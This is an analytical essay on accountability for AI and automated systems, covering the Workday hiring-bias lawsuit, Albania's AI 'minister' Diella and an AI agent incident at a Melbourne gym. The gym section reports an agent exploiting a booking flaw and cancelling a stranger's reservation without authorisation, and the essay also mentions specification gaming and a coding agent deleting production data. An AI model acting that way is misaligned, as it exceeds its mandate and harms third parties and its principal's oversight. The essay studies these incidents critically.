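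To obtain this order, Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and its sole effect was that they would receive notice of the case. News reports sometimes mistake it for a victory on the merits. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds suitable past applicants.

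In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy", but two federal appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit had accepted this one, so it is more respectable than Bussing suggests. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, and Judge Lin refused, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Workday can still raise it on appeal after a final judgment.

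The plaintiffs had more success with California law in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, which was enough of a connection to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. Judge Lin also held that under California's statute an agent is liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are, which partly makes up for leaving the employers out.

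The plaintiffs have asked to represent whole classes of applicants as well as the people who opted in, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to deny that request and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

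Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each chooses and configures its own features, and that each organisation's recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The three disputed features also came from two companies, which trained them on different data.

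Workday's objections to the evidence may be more damaging. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs themselves reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, an employer's use of Workday's platform is poor evidence that Workday's AI played any part in a rejection, and Mobley's original inference from his hundred failed applications is much weaker.

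However, the comparison does not show that the software is unbiased. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a biased tool could make older applicants' odds considerably worse without changing the kind of answer they received. Testing for bias would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced, both with the features on and with them off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it.

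### What an audit can prove

An audit of hiring software usually starts with a comparison like this. The auditor counts how many people in each group applied and how many advanced. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants go through the same screening, and 50 of the younger ones advance but only 30 of the older ones. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives

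0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

US regulators customarily treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of disparate impact. Another ten older applicants would have had to advance for the ratio to reach 0.8.

A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate. With groups of this size, luck alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. In smaller groups, the same ratio is much weaker evidence. If five of ten younger applicants and three of ten older ones advance, one more success in the older group would raise the ratio to 0.8.

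Even if the gap is reliable, the software may not have caused it. The older applicants may have had fewer of the skills the job required, or recruiters may have ignored the software and preferred younger people. The ratio also does not prove that anyone intended the result or broke the law. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if there is a good enough reason for it, such as the real demands of the job.

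A tool can also pass the test and still do harm. If an employer screens people in three stages and the ratio at each is 0.85, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is about 0.61. Combining results across jobs can also hide a problem, because a tool may disadvantage older applicants for sales jobs but favour them for accounting jobs, leaving the total balanced. Chang cites *Connecticut v. Teal*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory earlier step.

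### The bias tests that stayed private

Workday has tested its own software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the code, the data and the results. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ruled that Workday could withhold all three under attorney-client privilege. This privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice.

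The plaintiffs had argued that the privilege covers conversations with lawyers but not facts or code written by engineers. But Workday's in-house counsel had declared that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that no regulator had received the results. This mattered because, as Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains, raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to collect and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Judge Beeler considered that Workday's lawyers had done more than order the tests.

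Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", and the plaintiffs argued that it could not advertise the tests and then hide them. Judge Beeler disagreed, because Workday had not relied on the results in court. On 24 June Judge Lin upheld her decision, according to Houston Harbaugh. Workday could lose this protection if it told a jury that its tests had found no bias.

The plaintiffs could still do their own audit if they had the applicants' records, which another part of the order addressed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that Judge Beeler did not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday had no legal right to demand that data from its customers, so it did not legally control the data. Yet when the plaintiffs demanded records from third parties, some told them to ask Workday.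 Judge Beeler urged the two sides to find a solution. This is a frustrating case of distance through intermediaries, since the applicants know roughly where the evidence is but its holders refer them to one another.

Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports may help show what Workday knew about disparities. But they are a poor substitute for an audit, because they mainly count Workday's employees, not everyone its software assessed.

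There is a reasonable case for keeping bias tests private. A company might stop testing if it had to give every bad result to its opponents, and testing in confidence may let it find and fix a fault before it harms more applicants. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, advises its clients to have lawyers choose the data from the beginning and to keep these tests separate from any that regulators require.

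Applicants cannot tell whether a company found no bias, found some and corrected it, or found some and kept selling. The lawyers who receive the results advise the company, so the results never reach what Bovens calls a forum. A public statement that the company tests for bias then attracts trust without giving anyone a way to check whether that trust is deserved.

A regulator could investigate on the applicants' behalf, but Maatman and colleagues report that the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close all disparate-impact investigations, following an order from President Trump. Applicants now depend more heavily on private lawsuits, and so on the kind of evidence that Judge Beeler's order keeps from them.

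### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditors calculate ratios like the one above for sex, race and ethnicity. They do not have to do so for age or disability, so even a perfect audit result might provide no evidence about the claim that the 15,000 people have joined.

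Few employers appear to publish anything. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

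Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills mentions a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. Enforcing the law is difficult, as is deciding whether Workday is an agent, because both require someone to establish how much recruiters rely on the software. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can post nothing and tell applicants nothing, so those applicants have no reason to suspect they have anything to complain about.

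## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella, after the Albanian word for "sun", would join his cabinet and free public tenders of corruption. The Council of Ministers' website presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but it is unclear whether Diella has any of a minister's powers.

### From help desk to cabinet

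Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians can use about 95% of state services. It answers questions and guides people to the service they need. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI also runs the portal and the state's other IT systems. The newspaper Tirana Times describes the agency as an office under the prime minister's authority.

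According to the Council of Ministers, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. The portal's existing systems produced those documents. This was help-desk work, and issuing a certificate does not involve choosing between rival companies.

Rama's plan for tenders was more ambitious. He said that AI would take over the power to choose winners from ministries in a "step-by-step" process, Brussels Signal (2025) reported. Later descriptions are more modest. In January 2026, Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report, described the assessment of bids as still to come. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not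 yet fully explained how.

According to Koha, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), which reported two months later that Diella was technically still a chatbot. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it was making decisions autonomously. That month, Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai.

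Even an advisory role could give Diella power over tenders. If it ranked the bids and an official always approved the top one, it would in effect choose the winner, just as Workday's software would if recruiters considered only its grades. The official would need to know why a bid ranked first and be free to disagree with the ranking.

### What the decree says

Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, signs the decrees that appoint ministers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that he approved a cabinet of sixteen that did not include Diella. Article 2 of the decree gave the prime minister "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) places this clause in the decree that made Rama prime minister.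 Reports give dates from 12 to 19 September but agree on the substance. Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports that Begaj avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution.

Legally, then, Diella looks more like the prime minister's project than a member of his cabinet. The decree at least makes clear which human is responsible for it, which the applicants in the Workday case are still trying to establish in court. It is less clear about what he is responsible for. If Diella ranked the wrong bidder first, "functioning" could mean that Rama must answer for the award as though he had made it, or only that he must have the software repaired.

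DW reports that under Article 100 of the constitution every member of the Council of Ministers must be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" cannot be separated from a physical person who is accountable to citizens. The government replied in a speech by its avatar, Diella, which Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, quotes as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". This reply addresses what Diella is made of, but Hazizaj's objection concerns a minister's duties, of which giving speeches is only a small part.

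The objection is weaker if Diella is a minister in name only, since the constitution presumably does not stop a prime minister from calling a chatbot a minister. It would become serious if Diella began to award contracts. The opposition Democratic Party said in September 2025 that it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*, but the court does not appear to have ruled on Diella.

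### Who answers in Diella's place

Ministers are accountable mainly through politics. Voters elect a parliament, parliament supports a government, and ministers run departments on the government's behalf. Those who delegate power at each step can demand an explanation and take the power back. A minister can lose office over a subordinate's blunder without having broken any law, which gives ministers a reason to supervise their departments.

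This chain normally begins in Albania's parliament, which votes on the president's decrees appointing and dismissing ministers, as its representative explained in a case described in ACQJ's *The Balluku Case*. Diella was not among the sixteen, so parliament approved it at most indirectly.

Parliament can then question a minister. On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor, and the screens in the chamber showed a video of the avatar speaking, which members could not question. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. A live chatbot could reply, but members would still need Rama to explain why the government relied on it and AKSHI's director to explain how the agency had configured it. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy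 or programme. The opposition's protest contributed to this, but Rama, who could have answered questions, faced fewer of them.

Dismissal works even less well, because Rama could switch Diella off without anyone losing a job. To impose a political penalty on the person responsible, parliament would have to remove the prime minister and bring down his government. Few members would do that over one bad tender, and Manila Bulletin notes that Rama's Socialists have enough seats to govern alone. A human procurement minister could resign over the same mistake while the government stayed in office. Without a human minister, the person most likely to lose a job is the director of AKSHI, a civil servant outside the cabinet.

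Prosecution is easiest to judge by comparison with a human minister. On 31 October 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) announced that they had indicted Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister. They alleged that she had manipulated procurement for the €190 million Llogara Tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). A special court suspended her from office. Rama asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the suspension, and a lawyer for the president argued that the constitution does not allow anyone to suspend a minister. The court's eight judges split evenly, according to its *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026). The tie meant that the appeal failed and Balluku stayed suspended, according to Euronews Albania's *Albania’s Constitutional Court rejects government appeal, upholds Balluku’s suspension*.

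The procedure was slow and contested, but it involved a person whom a court could suspend and prosecutors could charge. Diella has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to find a human who had taken a bribe or rigged the settings. The decree would not make Rama criminally liable for Diella's mistakes, since serious crimes normally require some wrongdoing of one's own. A human minister who honestly chose the wrong bidder would not normally go to prison either, so the gap is smaller than it seems.

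Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has already sued over the avatar. She says she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for an assistant on e-Albania and learned of the ministerial role from television. Shehu reports that she is seeking €1 million and has named four defendants: the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. The government says the claim has no basis. Whatever the claim's merits, Bisha could identify Diella's principals because they are publicly known.

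### The case for taking officials out of tenders

Rama's argument starts from Albania's small size. Koha quotes him as calling Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair and transparent. An official who evaluates bids may be related to a bidder, owe somebody a favour or need the money. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. It could apply the same criteria to every bid and record each step, and the government says that auditors will be able to check its decisions. In September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

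The argument is strongest for routine services. A clerk who no longer handles an application cannot demand money to speed it up. But that benefit comes from moving services online, which Albania had done before it gave the assistant the title of minister. The argument is weaker for tenders because somebody has to decide what the state needs, how much to pay and which qualities matter in a bidder.

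### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 a special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK had investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million in total. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), prosecutors say that officials chose winners in advance, inflated contract values and steered millions of euros to companies linked to the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, and that competitors faced threats and violence. IntelliNews, citing an investigation by a network of journalists, adds that officials allegedly received cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

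No trial court has considered any of this. As of mid-August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted anyone. French authorities had arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. Karçanaj was still under investigation on 3 November. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that day that the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month. She also may not leave the country.

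The development of Diella is not among the suspect tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money, a claim that goes well beyond what prosecutors have alleged. The investigation matters because, until December, the two accused officials led the agency that runs the software meant to keep tenders free of corruption. Asked about the accusations, Rama said that "we have to wait and see".

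### Whoever sets the weights

A bribe to the software would achieve nothing, but a bribe to the person who configures it might. Suppose two companies bid to supply servers, and the software scores each from 0 to 100 on price and on experience. Company A gets 90 for price and 60 for experience, and company B gets 60 and 90. If price counts for 60% of the total, the scores are

A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

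B: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72

and A wins. If price counts for only 40%, B wins by 78 to 72. Both weightings are defensible, so an official who knows who will bid can pick the winner by choosing between them. The software would apply its rules consistently either way, and its record would be complete and accurate.

Software that only compares bids would also have missed much of what prosecutors allege at AKSHI. It could not detect that a competitor had dropped a complaint because of a threat, or that officials had inflated a contract before inviting offers. It could stop an evaluator from quietly favouring a relative, and a better system might flag prices far above the market rate. These would be real improvements, but corrupt officials would still have many other opportunities.

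Centralising the decisions also increases the harm one corrupt person could do. A corrupt evaluator can skew the tenders in one ministry, whereas a corrupt administrator of a national system could skew them in every ministry. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns of corruption "on a new scale". But outsiders can inspect one set of rules more easily than the private reasoning of hundreds of officials, if they can see the rules and every change to them. Software could therefore reduce corruption if people independent of AKSHI and the prime minister controlled or at least checked its configuration.

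So far the public has little information with which to check Diella. In October 2025 DW found that the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. Semanaj told DW that Albania needed to invest in oversight along with AI. The EU's AI Act, which includes rules on human oversight, does not yet bind the country. The government's promise of auditable decisions leaves open who will audit them. If the auditor reports to the prime minister, there will be a complete record of the decisions but no independent forum to judge them. The government may not always be able to publish that record either, since AKSHI ran several of the contracts under investigation as state secrets.

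## A personal assistant that exceeded its instructions

Albania's government promises that auditors will be able to check Diella's decisions, but a personal assistant usually has only its owner to check it. In August 2026 ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported that one assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to move its owner up.

### What happened at the gym

The owner, whom ABC News called Andrew, used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model carry out tasks through a person's e-mail, calendar and other online services. He found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked the agent to do it. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and could reserve classes months ahead. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*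 (2026) places the gym in Melbourne and identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent replied that the booking software did not check whether people cancelling a reservation were cancelling their own. It had tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation had gone through, so it told Andrew he had "moved from #4 to #3 already."

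Andrew asked the agent to put the person back. It replied that it could not, because the booking software had let it remove another customer but would not let it add one. He later had the agent write to the software's maker to warn it about the flaw.

The public account comes from Andrew and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age found many readers who suspected him of exaggerating. But web software often lacks checks of this kind, so the story is technically plausible.

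A day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published advice about the incident. ASD linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its literal objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review and approve their actions, particularly those that may affect other people. It told organisations that agents might find and exploit flaws in their online services quickly and on a large scale.

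The advice about approval fits this case better than the advice about low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class is about as low-risk as a task can be, but the agent used a method that Andrew had not chosen and that put someone else at risk.

### What each party knew

No court appears to have considered the incident, and a place on the waiting list is worth too little to sue over. But an agent could do the same thing to a queue for hospital appointments, and the person harmed would want to know who should be held responsible.

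Andrew is the obvious person to hold accountable. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) rightly calls his request to book a class "innocuous". His question about the waiting list is harder to excuse. The agent had already told him that it could get around the gym's booking limit, and people normally move up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them leaves, so he had reason to suspect that it would look for another way around the rules. Still, he had only asked whether the move was possible, and he did not know that the agent would find out by trying it on a real person.

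That makes a criminal case against him weak. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data as one of the main Australian computer offences. The prosecution must prove that the accused intended the access or modification and knew it was unauthorised, but Andrew learned of the cancellation only afterwards. Data is "restricted" only if an access control system protects it, so the missing check would give his lawyer a second argument. After OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems in July 2026, the American law professor Ryan Calo similarly said that a company or individual "would have to be at least reckless" for a prosecution to succeed (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

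Civil law has other tests. Neely (2026) reports in *The Perp Walk* that a US appeals court recently considered a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent shops for its customers. The court treated the customer, not Perplexity, as the party accessing Amazon's website. By analogy, Andrew, not the companies behind his agent, accessed the gym's booking system. Neely cautions that the ruling concerned one claim at a preliminary stage. Permission to enter a system also does not imply permission to change other people's bookings.

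OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the incident was a "pretty fun" case and could have happened with any harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. This is a poor defence, because if every harness carries the risk, their makers can hardly call it unforeseeable. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told the magazine that OpenClaw supplies tools and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails". Although Steinberger could not have known about this gym, he could have foreseen that some user's agent would eventually find a system that somebody had left unsecured.

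Much the same is true of the model's developer. Steinberger pointed out that nobody had specified which model Andrew used, and said that the leading developers' latest models usually refuse to behave like this. If he is right, a different model might have refused, and an investigator would need to establish who chose this one and what its developer's tests had found. Even then, it is unclear what a court could do with the answer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents' acts, especially for model developers.

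The company behind the booking software could have prevented the removal most easily, by adding one check. It may not have known about the flaw until Andrew's e-mail arrived, but finding such flaws was its job. Shafiabady observed that AI had not created the vulnerability, only found it faster than a human would. The stranger probably had no contract with this company either, but did have one with the gym, so the gym is the natural place to complain. Its staff could have restored the lost place in a minute if they had known about the removal.

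Andrew Kay, an executive at the security company Illumio, described the user's goal as the trigger, the AI's autonomy as the accelerant and the booking system's broken authorisation as the vulnerability. This is a fair account of the causes, but it does not divide the responsibility, because each party could say that nothing would have happened without the other two.

### When the principal suffers the loss

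In April 2026 a coding agent working for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production data, the live records on which its service depended. This loss was far more serious than a place in a gym class, but it is clearer who was accountable to whom. PocketOS had chosen the agent and given it work, and it also suffered the damage. It could complain to its suppliers under its contracts with them, and its customers had contracts with PocketOS.

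Those contracts may not have been generous. Cheong and colleagues note in *Agents Aren't Agents* that AI providers often use their terms of service to cap liability, rule out class actions and send disputes to arbitration. But a business can read the terms beforehand and, if it dislikes them, keep separate backups, buy insurance or do the work without an agent. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because it could lose its own data.

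The stranger had accepted no terms from Andrew, OpenClaw or Anthropic and could not have taken any of these precautions. Meanwhile, Andrew moved up a place. Economists call a loss that falls on someone outside the arrangement an externality. People who can impose such losses tend to take too little care, because they get the benefits without bearing the losses.

### Hidden information, hidden action and incomplete instructions

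Economists explain delegation with principal-agent theory, which deals with people who depend on someone they cannot fully observe or instruct. The theory identifies several difficulties, all of which arise in the gym case.

Hidden information means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. Andrew's agent had discovered that the booking software did not check cancellations, which Andrew did not know. The information may also concern the agent itself. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose user sees its recommendations but not the developer's instructions to favour retailers that share their revenue.

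Hidden action means that the principal can see a result but not how the agent achieved it. If the agent had told Andrew only that he was now third, he would probably have assumed that somebody had dropped out. In fact it told him straight away what it had done, so the action was hidden for only a few minutes, but those were the minutes in which he could have prevented it.

Instructions are incomplete because nobody can anticipate every situation. Andrew did not tell the agent to leave other people's reservations alone, and few people would think to. A human assistant would have known to do so anyway, and would have understood that "can you move me up?" usually means "is there a proper way to do this?"

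### Remedies that work on people

The traditional remedies for these problems are pay, monitoring, reputation and dismissal. Pay is the one that economists have studied most. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer but cannot tell whether he is working carefully. Careful work costs the roofer an extra $200 in time and raises the chance that the roof will stay dry for a year from 60% to 90%. The homeowner offers a bonus, B, if it does. Working carefully is worthwhile for the roofer if

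0.9B − 200 ≥ 0.6B

which means that B must be at least $667. With a bonus of that size, the homeowner does not have to watch him work.

The calculation assumes that the roofer wants money and would rather avoid effort, but an AI agent has no use for a bonus. Developers train models with numerical rewards, which is a little like paying them by results, but training ends before someone like Andrew gives an instruction, and he cannot adjust it. If the reward measures the wrong thing, a model can also learn the shortcuts that ASD warned about.

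The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. Monitoring seems to survive this argument best, since software can record its every step and, unlike a person, isn't bothered by being watched. But Andrew received an honest report too late to act on it. If he had followed each step as it happened, he might have stopped the cancellation, but he would have spent longer supervising the booking than making it himself.

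Reputation and dismissal fail more completely. Cheong and colleagues imagine a seller who tells an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human estate agent refuses for fear of losing her licence, being sued by the buyers and finding that her insurance does not cover fraud. A language model without safety rules drafts the description. The estate agent's self-interest protects the buyers, even though she works for the seller. Similarly, a human assistant sent to book Andrew's class might have worried about being banned from the gym.

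Andrew can delete his agent, which would protect other members of his gym from it. The same model will keep working for its other users, and the deletion will not deter other agents. The companies that make models and harnesses do care about losing customers or their reputation, so these remedies can still work indirectly. But Cheong and colleagues warn that a company facing liability might protect itself by discarding its logs or splitting its system between jurisdictions, which would not make the agent safer.

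### Whether agency law fits software

Cheong and colleagues think that applying agency law to software is a category mistake. The law assumes that one person instructs another, who then deals with a third. But the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the maker of the surrounding software and the user all shape what an AI agent does. People can also be confused about whose agent it is. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent to find a flight for under $300 may feel that it is working for him, but in law the airline is the principal and he is at best the third party.

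Loyalty is a further problem. A human agent generally has to serve one principal's interests alone unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise. An AI agent cannot do this, because the developer's rules take priority over the user's instructions, mostly for safety. An agent that obeyed only its user would carry out even illegal or harmful orders, and other scholars have called such an agent an "AI henchman".

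Vicarious liability does not transfer easily to AI agents either. To decide whether an employer must pay for an employee's wrong, courts ask whether the act fell within the scope of the job or served the employee's private purposes. Software seldom has private purposes. Cheong and colleagues conclude that it is more natural to treat everything an AI agent does as within the scope of its job and to hold its provider fully responsible.

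This works for a company that runs an agent and offers it as a service. It works less well for Andrew, who set up the harness himself and connected it to someone else's model. He owned the agent, and no single provider had clearly undertaken to act for him.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl see more value in agency law. In *AI Agents and the Law*, they treat the legal idea of implied authority as a guide to how an AI agent should fill gaps in its instructions. They also criticise computer scientists for neglecting two of agency law's other concerns, loyalty and the people an agent deals with. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they reject legal personhood for AI agents and argue that humans are responsible for what agents do. Programs interact through interfaces that can refuse a request, and Desai and Riedl think this could make rogue behaviour unlikely, perhaps even less likely than rules make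 it among human agents.

The gym case partly supports them, since the booking system could have prevented the removal by rejecting one request. It also shows how much their optimism depends on other people's software. An agent can try to gain access to thousands of websites, and some of their owners will have forgotten to secure them.

The two sides are closer than the title *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests. Neither thinks software can be a legal agent, and both want humans to be accountable for it. They disagree about whether the old rules are still useful. In the gym case, the rules resolve one question well and another badly.

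The agent exceeded its instructions and had no actual authority to cancel a stranger's reservation, even though Andrew had never prohibited it. No sensible assistant would believe that a request to move up a waiting list includes permission to do that.

Agency law gives a bad answer on who pays. If a human agent exceeds her authority, the loss often falls on her, but an AI agent has no money to cover it. Apparent authority does not help the stranger, because the stranger had made no deal with Andrew's agent and did not know it existed.

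The Australian law firm Mallesons avoids the problem by leaving agency law aside. Its *Agentic AI* notes that principals generally do not answer for human agents who truly go rogue, nor employers for employees who go off "on a frolic of their own". But AI agents are IT systems, not legal agents or employees, so the firm thinks organisations should assume that they will be liable for whatever their AI agents do. The firm knew of no Australian case on the subject.

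This is prudent advice for a company, but it does not guarantee that a victim will win. If an AI agent is only a tool, its owner can't argue that it went off on a frolic, but the victim can't rely on vicarious liability and has to prove that the owner was negligent. The case that Andrew was negligent would probably rest on his second request, because by then the agent had told him it could get around the gym's rules.

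### Controlling the agent by design

Because an AI agent does not respond to a bonus or the threat of dismissal, its principal has to rely more on limiting what it can do. Some of the limits engineers and regulators recommend would have worked at the gym, depending on who set them and where.

An agent should have access only to what its task requires. A coding agent that can read production data but not delete it cannot cause a loss like the one at PocketOS. Andrew's agent needed to see the timetable, make reservations in his name and cancel them. If he had given it a tool with only those functions, the stranger would have kept the place. An instruction to use only those functions would have been weaker, since an agent can misread an instruction or find a reason not to follow it. But few owners know how to build such a tool, and people choose an assistant like OpenClaw because it can use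 services that nobody has prepared for it. The booking system was a more reliable place for this limit, since it could have restricted every customer's software to that customer's own reservations, but Andrew had no control over it.

**Approval before irreversible acts.** The agent could have asked Andrew before it cancelled anything. He was alarmed when he found out, so he would probably have refused. But a rule requiring approval only for irreversible acts might not have made it ask. Cancelling a reservation looks reversible because one can usually book again. The agent reported that it could not undo the removal, but only after Andrew asked it to do so. A rule covering every act that affects another person's account would have been safer, but it would still have left the decision to Andrew, the one person who stood to gain from approval. Cheong and colleagues add that a company can use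 approvals to present a harmful result as the user's own decision. How carefully people read such requests is a separate problem for the EU's rules on human oversight.

A log of the agent's actions could have helped someone restore the stranger's place, though it would not have prevented the loss. Andrew's conversation with the agent was such a record, and it is the reason anyone knows what happened, but he was free to delete it. The booking company's log would be more useful to the stranger, as long as it recorded which account sent the cancellation. Without that detail, the gym might have concluded that the stranger had cancelled, and the stranger might have blamed a glitch.

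**Duties to third parties.** A developer can train a model to refuse to harm people outside the conversation, whatever the user wants. Steinberger expected the latest models to refuse in this way. Of these measures, only this one would have protected the stranger without relying on Andrew's good will or the booking company's competence. Training makes a refusal likely but cannot guarantee it. An agent also has to recognise that its act will harm someone, and Andrew's agent may not have recognised this, since it described the removal as a test.

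This last measure works only because the developer's rules override the user's wishes. Cheong and colleagues argue that this divided loyalty makes an AI agent a poor legal agent, but it would have benefited the person at the top of the waiting list.

### The duty of loyalty in the AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Congress would have the opposite effect, for understandable reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee.

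Senator Mark Warner's bill mainly aims to increase competition. It would require large online platforms to let customers appoint an AI agent from any registered provider, and to give that agent the same access as the customer. The draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. An agent with access to someone's e-mail, shopping accounts and credit cards could do that person a great deal of damage, so the bill would impose duties in return for access. Warner's office, in its summary *AI AGENT Act*, describes the central duty as "a duty of loyalty to their user".

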